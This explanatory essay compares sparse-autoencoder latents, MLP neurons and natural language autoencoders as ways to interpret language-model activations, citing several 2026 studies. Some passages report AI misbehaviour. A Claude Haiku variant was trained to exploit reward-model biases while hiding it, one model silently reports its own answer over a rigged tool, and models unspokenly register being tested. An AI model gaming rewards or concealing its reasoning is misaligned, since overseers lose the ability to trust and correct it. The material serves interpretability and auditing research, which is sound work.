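Templeton and colleagues compared latents with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each latent in a sample, they searched the earlier layers for a neuron active on the same tokens. For 82% of the latents, no neuron's activity had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent's. Automatic labels also fitted randomly chosen latents better than randomly chosen neurons.

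The correlations show that most latents are not copies of single neurons. They are weaker evidence that no neuron detects the same concept, because a correlation counts a neuron's faint activity along with its strong responses. Suppose a latent has strength 1 on one token in 1,000 and 0 elsewhere, so its standard deviation $\sigma_L$ is about 0.032. Suppose a neuron rises by 10 on exactly the same tokens, but also fluctuates everywhere with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is

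$$r = \frac{10\,\sigma_L}{\sqrt{100\,\sigma_L^2 + 1}} \approx \frac{0.316}{\sqrt{1.1}} \approx 0.30$$

Anyone who looked only at the neuron's strongest activations would give it the same label as the latent. So we can't tell from the 82% figure how much of a neuron's faint activity matters to the model. The newer work on neurons starts with this question.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

The AI company Goodfire introduced a desktop interface for controlling Llama 3 8B through sparse autoencoder latents in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, but had deprecated the interface by February 2026. Researchers at the company now argue that neurons are readable if one looks at their strong activations and at what they do in a circuit.

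In current models such as Qwen and Llama, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g^\top h)\,(u^\top h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

It then adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is the neuron's column of output weights. The vector $g$ acts as a gate. If $g^\top h = 4$ and $u^\top h = -3$, then $a$ is about −11.8. If $g^\top h$ is −4 instead, the gate is nearly shut and $a$ is about 0.2. A strong activation can therefore be positive or negative, and each sign, or *pole*, may need its own label.

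In a rough audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how weak an activation one includes and what one counts as a single job. For example, one neuron activates strongly on the *Titanic* and weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

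Cammarata attributes the offshoots to neurons growing by generalising. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this view neurons combine related things, whereas under superposition they would combine unrelated things that happen not to interfere. The essay also draws on InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars, much as latents split in wider dictionaries.

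A chain of associations like the one from "iy" to "do it yourself" could connect many things after the fact, so the claim that a neuron's functions are related needs tests that it could fail. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran several such tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. For a loss of 2.0, that would lower the typical probability of the right token by about 6%. This supports the view that most of the faint activity matters little. But the remaining 7.8% is still a lot to read. If 4,000 neurons in a layer are available for a token, 312 would remain, compared with the 50 or 100 active latents in the Qwen dictionaries of Deng and colleagues. Loss on general text is also an insensitive measure of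 knowledge. Few tokens depend on a rare fact, so a model could lose its knowledge of a London borough without much change in its average loss.

To find a neuron's jobs, the team traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and then grouped similar traces into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "Tornado". AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description, which a separate model had to use in three ways:

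| Test | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: say whether the neuron fires in a passage | random text | 95% correct |
| Simulation: predict its strong activations token by token | the most that this procedure could restore after removing the neuron | 73% restored |
| Writing: produce text that makes it fire | the strongest activation in a corpus of 10 billion tokens | exceeded |

The 95% detection score is less impressive than it sounds, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionary scored 0.88 on a similar test, almost as high as their trained one. The score also doesn't show that neurons have better labels than latents, because the models and labelling methods differ.

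Simulation is more informative because it measures whether a description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. Removing the neuron does some damage, and putting back activations predicted from the description undoes part of it. The result covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's influence comes from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range. Templeton and colleagues gave the same defence of the Golden Gate Bridge latent's weak firings. If the defence holds for latents, it holds equally for neurons, which weakens the original case for dictionaries.

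In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had published a more direct comparison, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They traced circuits through MLP neurons and found them as sparse as circuits made of SAE latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. On prompts like the one about Dallas, small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as the state that contains the city, and steering those neurons changed the answer. The intermediate step of Texas can therefore be found without training a transcoder, although subject-verb agreement and US state capitals are both rather well-studied cases.

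### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron may fire on unrelated texts and still have the same effect each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, which promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John.

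To read what a neuron adds, Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, used the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. Leaving aside rescaling, it scores every token in the vocabulary by

$$s = W_U\,J_\ell\,w$$

where $w$ is the neuron's output vector, $W_U$ turns a final activation into token scores, and $J_\ell$ is the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final activation. Liu and Deng's output labels for latents leave out $J_\ell$, which amounts to assuming that the later layers pass the vector on unchanged. For the John neuron, the lens has to read $-w$, because its gate is open only when the activation is negative.

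A study published on 23 November 2026 found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to switch off many neurons, but these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

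The 1% figure measures something narrower than the older studies did. A neuron that fires for a hacking tool and for a Gospel counts as clean here because its output is "John" both times. This helps explain why the model wrote "John", but it is less useful for finding out what the input text is about, since the neuron fires for both topics. Deciding whether two concepts are unrelated is also a matter of judgement, as was deciding whether a neuron had one main job in Cammarata's audit.

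The lens describes a vector through single tokens, so it may reveal little about a concept with no obvious word. It is also an average over many positions in many texts, and Anthropic reported in October 2026 that very noisy gradients from some positions corrupt the average. A revised version groups similar activations, fits a separate map to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts.

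The finding about facts is encouraging, but it resembles what a dictionary already showed on the Kobe Bryant prompt. A set of neurons related to a fact gives the reader a list of topics, and the reader still has to work out how they are connected.

Neurons do have one advantage for locating knowledge. Latents and written descriptions start from activations, while a neuron's input and output vectors are part of the weights, where the model stores its facts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, read these vectors without running the model on any text. They score each token against a neuron's weights and measure how far a few tokens stand out, using the kurtosis

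$$\kappa = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\left(\frac{s_v - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}\right)^4$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Scores with a bell-shaped distribution give 3. If 10 tokens out of 100,000 share one high score and the rest are at zero, the result is about 10,000. Neurons with a single coherent meaning tend to have high kurtosis, so the method rotates neuron weights to find directions that raise it. That it improves matters to rotate them suggests that many neurons still mix several things.

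Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose the neurons without labelled examples, using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most strongly and their J-lens readouts. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search but worse than trained classifiers, just as latents tended to do worse than probes. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering directions. The neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested on cybersecurity knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it.

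### Describing an activation in words

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) replaces the list of latents with a short text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt in which the activation $h$ takes the place of one token's vector, and it writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
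2. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads $z$ without seeing $h$ and produces a vector $\hat{h}$.
3. Training adjusts both models to lower the average of $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$.

This is the same reconstruction error as an SAE's, except that the activation is reconstructed from a written description. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement because no gradient passes through a choice of words. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

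This objective does not require readable text. In early runs without any preparatory training, the verbaliser sometimes began producing garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty for drifting too far from that starting point. After the preparatory training alone, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and joint training raised this to 60–80%.

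Most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the descriptions' words, rather than in a private code that the two models might have developed. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

### What the descriptions recover and how the team checked them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". In Claude Opus 4.6, the description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" several times, before the model had written any of the second line. They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt a vector from each version and steered with the difference:

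$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \hat{h}_{\text{edited}} - \hat{h}_{\text{original}}$$

Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels much of the error they share, as an error-preserving SAE edit does. When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were incoherent.

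Another example bears more directly on what the model knows. The team gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. It showed that latents for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem and that the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

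Descriptions can also reveal things that a model never writes. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they mentioned the model being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never said so itself. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%, which came from two sessions that were both about designing evaluations. Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the team checked the rate by making prompts more realistic or by steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test. The rate generally moved in the expected direction. It isn't the probability that the model believed it was being tested, partly because one mention in 50 sampled tokens was enough for a transcript to count.

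The closest thing to a direct comparison between NLAs and SAEs was an audit of a modified Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier researchers had trained the model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in the reward models used to train chatbots, then taught it to exploit many of these biases while hiding that it did so. An AI agent had to find the cause of this behavior. Agents with an NLA could find it without access to the training data, while an SAE didn't reliably help in any configuration. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes, one of the biases, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected them.

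That comparison gave the NLA an advantage. The team trained both tools on generic text, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights, unlike the SAE's, already contained what that model had learned about the fictitious study. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from an NLA for a later layer didn't mention reward models at all.

### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which doesn't appear in the passage. Claims about the theme were right more often than names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the passage.

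The training objective helps to explain why a false detail can survive. Suppose an activation contains $\alpha k$, where $k$ is the direction for one particular king, and the description names another king with direction $k'$. If both directions have length one and the reconstructor adds $\alpha k'$, this part of the squared error is

$$\lVert \alpha k - \alpha k' \rVert^2 = 2\alpha^2\,(1 - k^\top k')$$

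Naming no king would leave an error of $\alpha^2$, so naming the wrong king is better than naming none if the two directions have a cosine above 1/2, which is plausible for kings of the same dynasty. Consistent with this, deleting a false but related claim in the experiments harmed the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, and deleting a true claim harmed it most. However, these differences were too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

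This can't be the whole explanation, because a vaguer phrase such as "a Joseon king" would supply what the two directions share and halve the error. Training should therefore gradually replace wrong names with vague ones, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The preparation probably contributes to the false claims. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its summaries from the whole text, and its instructions encouraged it to include specific examples. The verbaliser had to produce the same kind of summary from a single activation, which would have trained it to fill in details it had no access to.

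Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for recurring themes. They could check this pattern only for claims about the text, because there are no known correct answers for claims about what the model is thinking.

Descriptions can also mislead about factual knowledge, because the verbaliser has the same facts in its weights as the model it describes. If an activation at "France" encodes the country and nothing about its capital, the verbaliser could still write "Paris" by recalling the capital from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser may infer more than the activation encodes. One test would be to teach the target model an invented fact after the NLA is trained, and check whether the fact appears in the descriptions. This looks feasible because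 the same researchers found that an NLA transfers well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they didn't study this carefully.

### The three methods side by side

| | SAE latents | Neurons | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | fixed by the width chosen for training | fixed by the model, 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | anything that words can express |
| Coverage | misses rare concepts and whatever is in the reconstruction error | all that the MLPs add, but nothing that attention adds | 60–80% of the variance at one layer |
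| Causal test | change a latent's strength and keep the error | switch a neuron off or replace its activation | edit the text and steer with the difference |
| Cost | one long training run, then little per token | no training, but labels take many experiments | training two language models, then about 500 written tokens per activation |
| Likely false reading | a label that fits only the strongest firings | a related topic taken for the fact itself | a plausible invention, or the verbaliser's own knowledge |

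The London boroughs show how these differences trade off. Many of them had no latent even in Claude's largest dictionary, whereas a verbaliser can write the name of any borough. But a verbaliser tends to invent details such as exact names, and the name of a neighbouring borough would look just as convincing. When a latent is missing, researchers can at least see the gap and use a probe to check whether the model represents that borough.

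Neurons leave no reconstruction error, since an MLP's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons add, plus a constant in some models. But they don't cover the whole residual stream. When attention carries a fact from "France" to the end of the sentence, the fact doesn't pass through an MLP neuron.

Written descriptions take too much compute for some purposes. The joint training for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors. After that, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. Latents and probes could run on every token. Written descriptions are still practical for occasional use. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets anyone try the method on one layer each of a Gemma and a Llama model, and includes a warning that explanations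 can be incorrect.

We can't rank neurons, latents and written descriptions from the published scores, because the scores come from different models and measure different things. No one has yet tested all three on the same facts in the same model. Even the comparisons of neurons with latents are hard to combine. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several things people can mean when they say a unit has a single meaning, including that it fires on a coherent set of inputs and that it plays one causal role. The John neuron meets only one of these two criteria. In the RAVEL tests, "neurons" did at least as well as most latents, but these were coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons, so the tests don't help with the comparison either.

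### Replies from those who still favour dictionaries

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga defends dictionaries but admits that they leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained and never helped in agarriga's own research. The post predates the November studies, but some of its points apply to them. The residual stream has no special axes, so reading it requires some way to find directions. A circuit made of latents can also include the reconstruction error as a separate part. If that part matters, the researcher knows that the dictionary has missed something.

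Heap and colleagues found that labels score about as well on random transformers as on trained ones. In response, agarriga blames the automatic labelling more than the dictionaries, and expects the labelling to improve as language models do. But the argument applies to neurons too, since better labelling by AI agents is a large part of what has made them look readable.

Some evidence still counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image model, principal components gave more complete and interpretable explanations than neurons. Cammarata could answer that this is a fault of old architectures, as in InceptionV1. Neither result is much evidence about whether neurons or latents are better for reading a fact in a current language model.

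Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also think dictionaries and probes remain useful. Both are simple operations on the activation, so they presumably have less capacity to add information that the activation doesn't contain. They may also detect information that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor. In the calculator case, reading the descriptions was an easy way to find a possible explanation, and latents were then used to test it.

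Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to establish dictionaries, has changed its priorities. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main aim used to be a full account of models in terms of interpretable components, but over the past year it has moved towards work that can help with safety soon, such as monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work needs now, so the change doesn't settle which components were the right ones.
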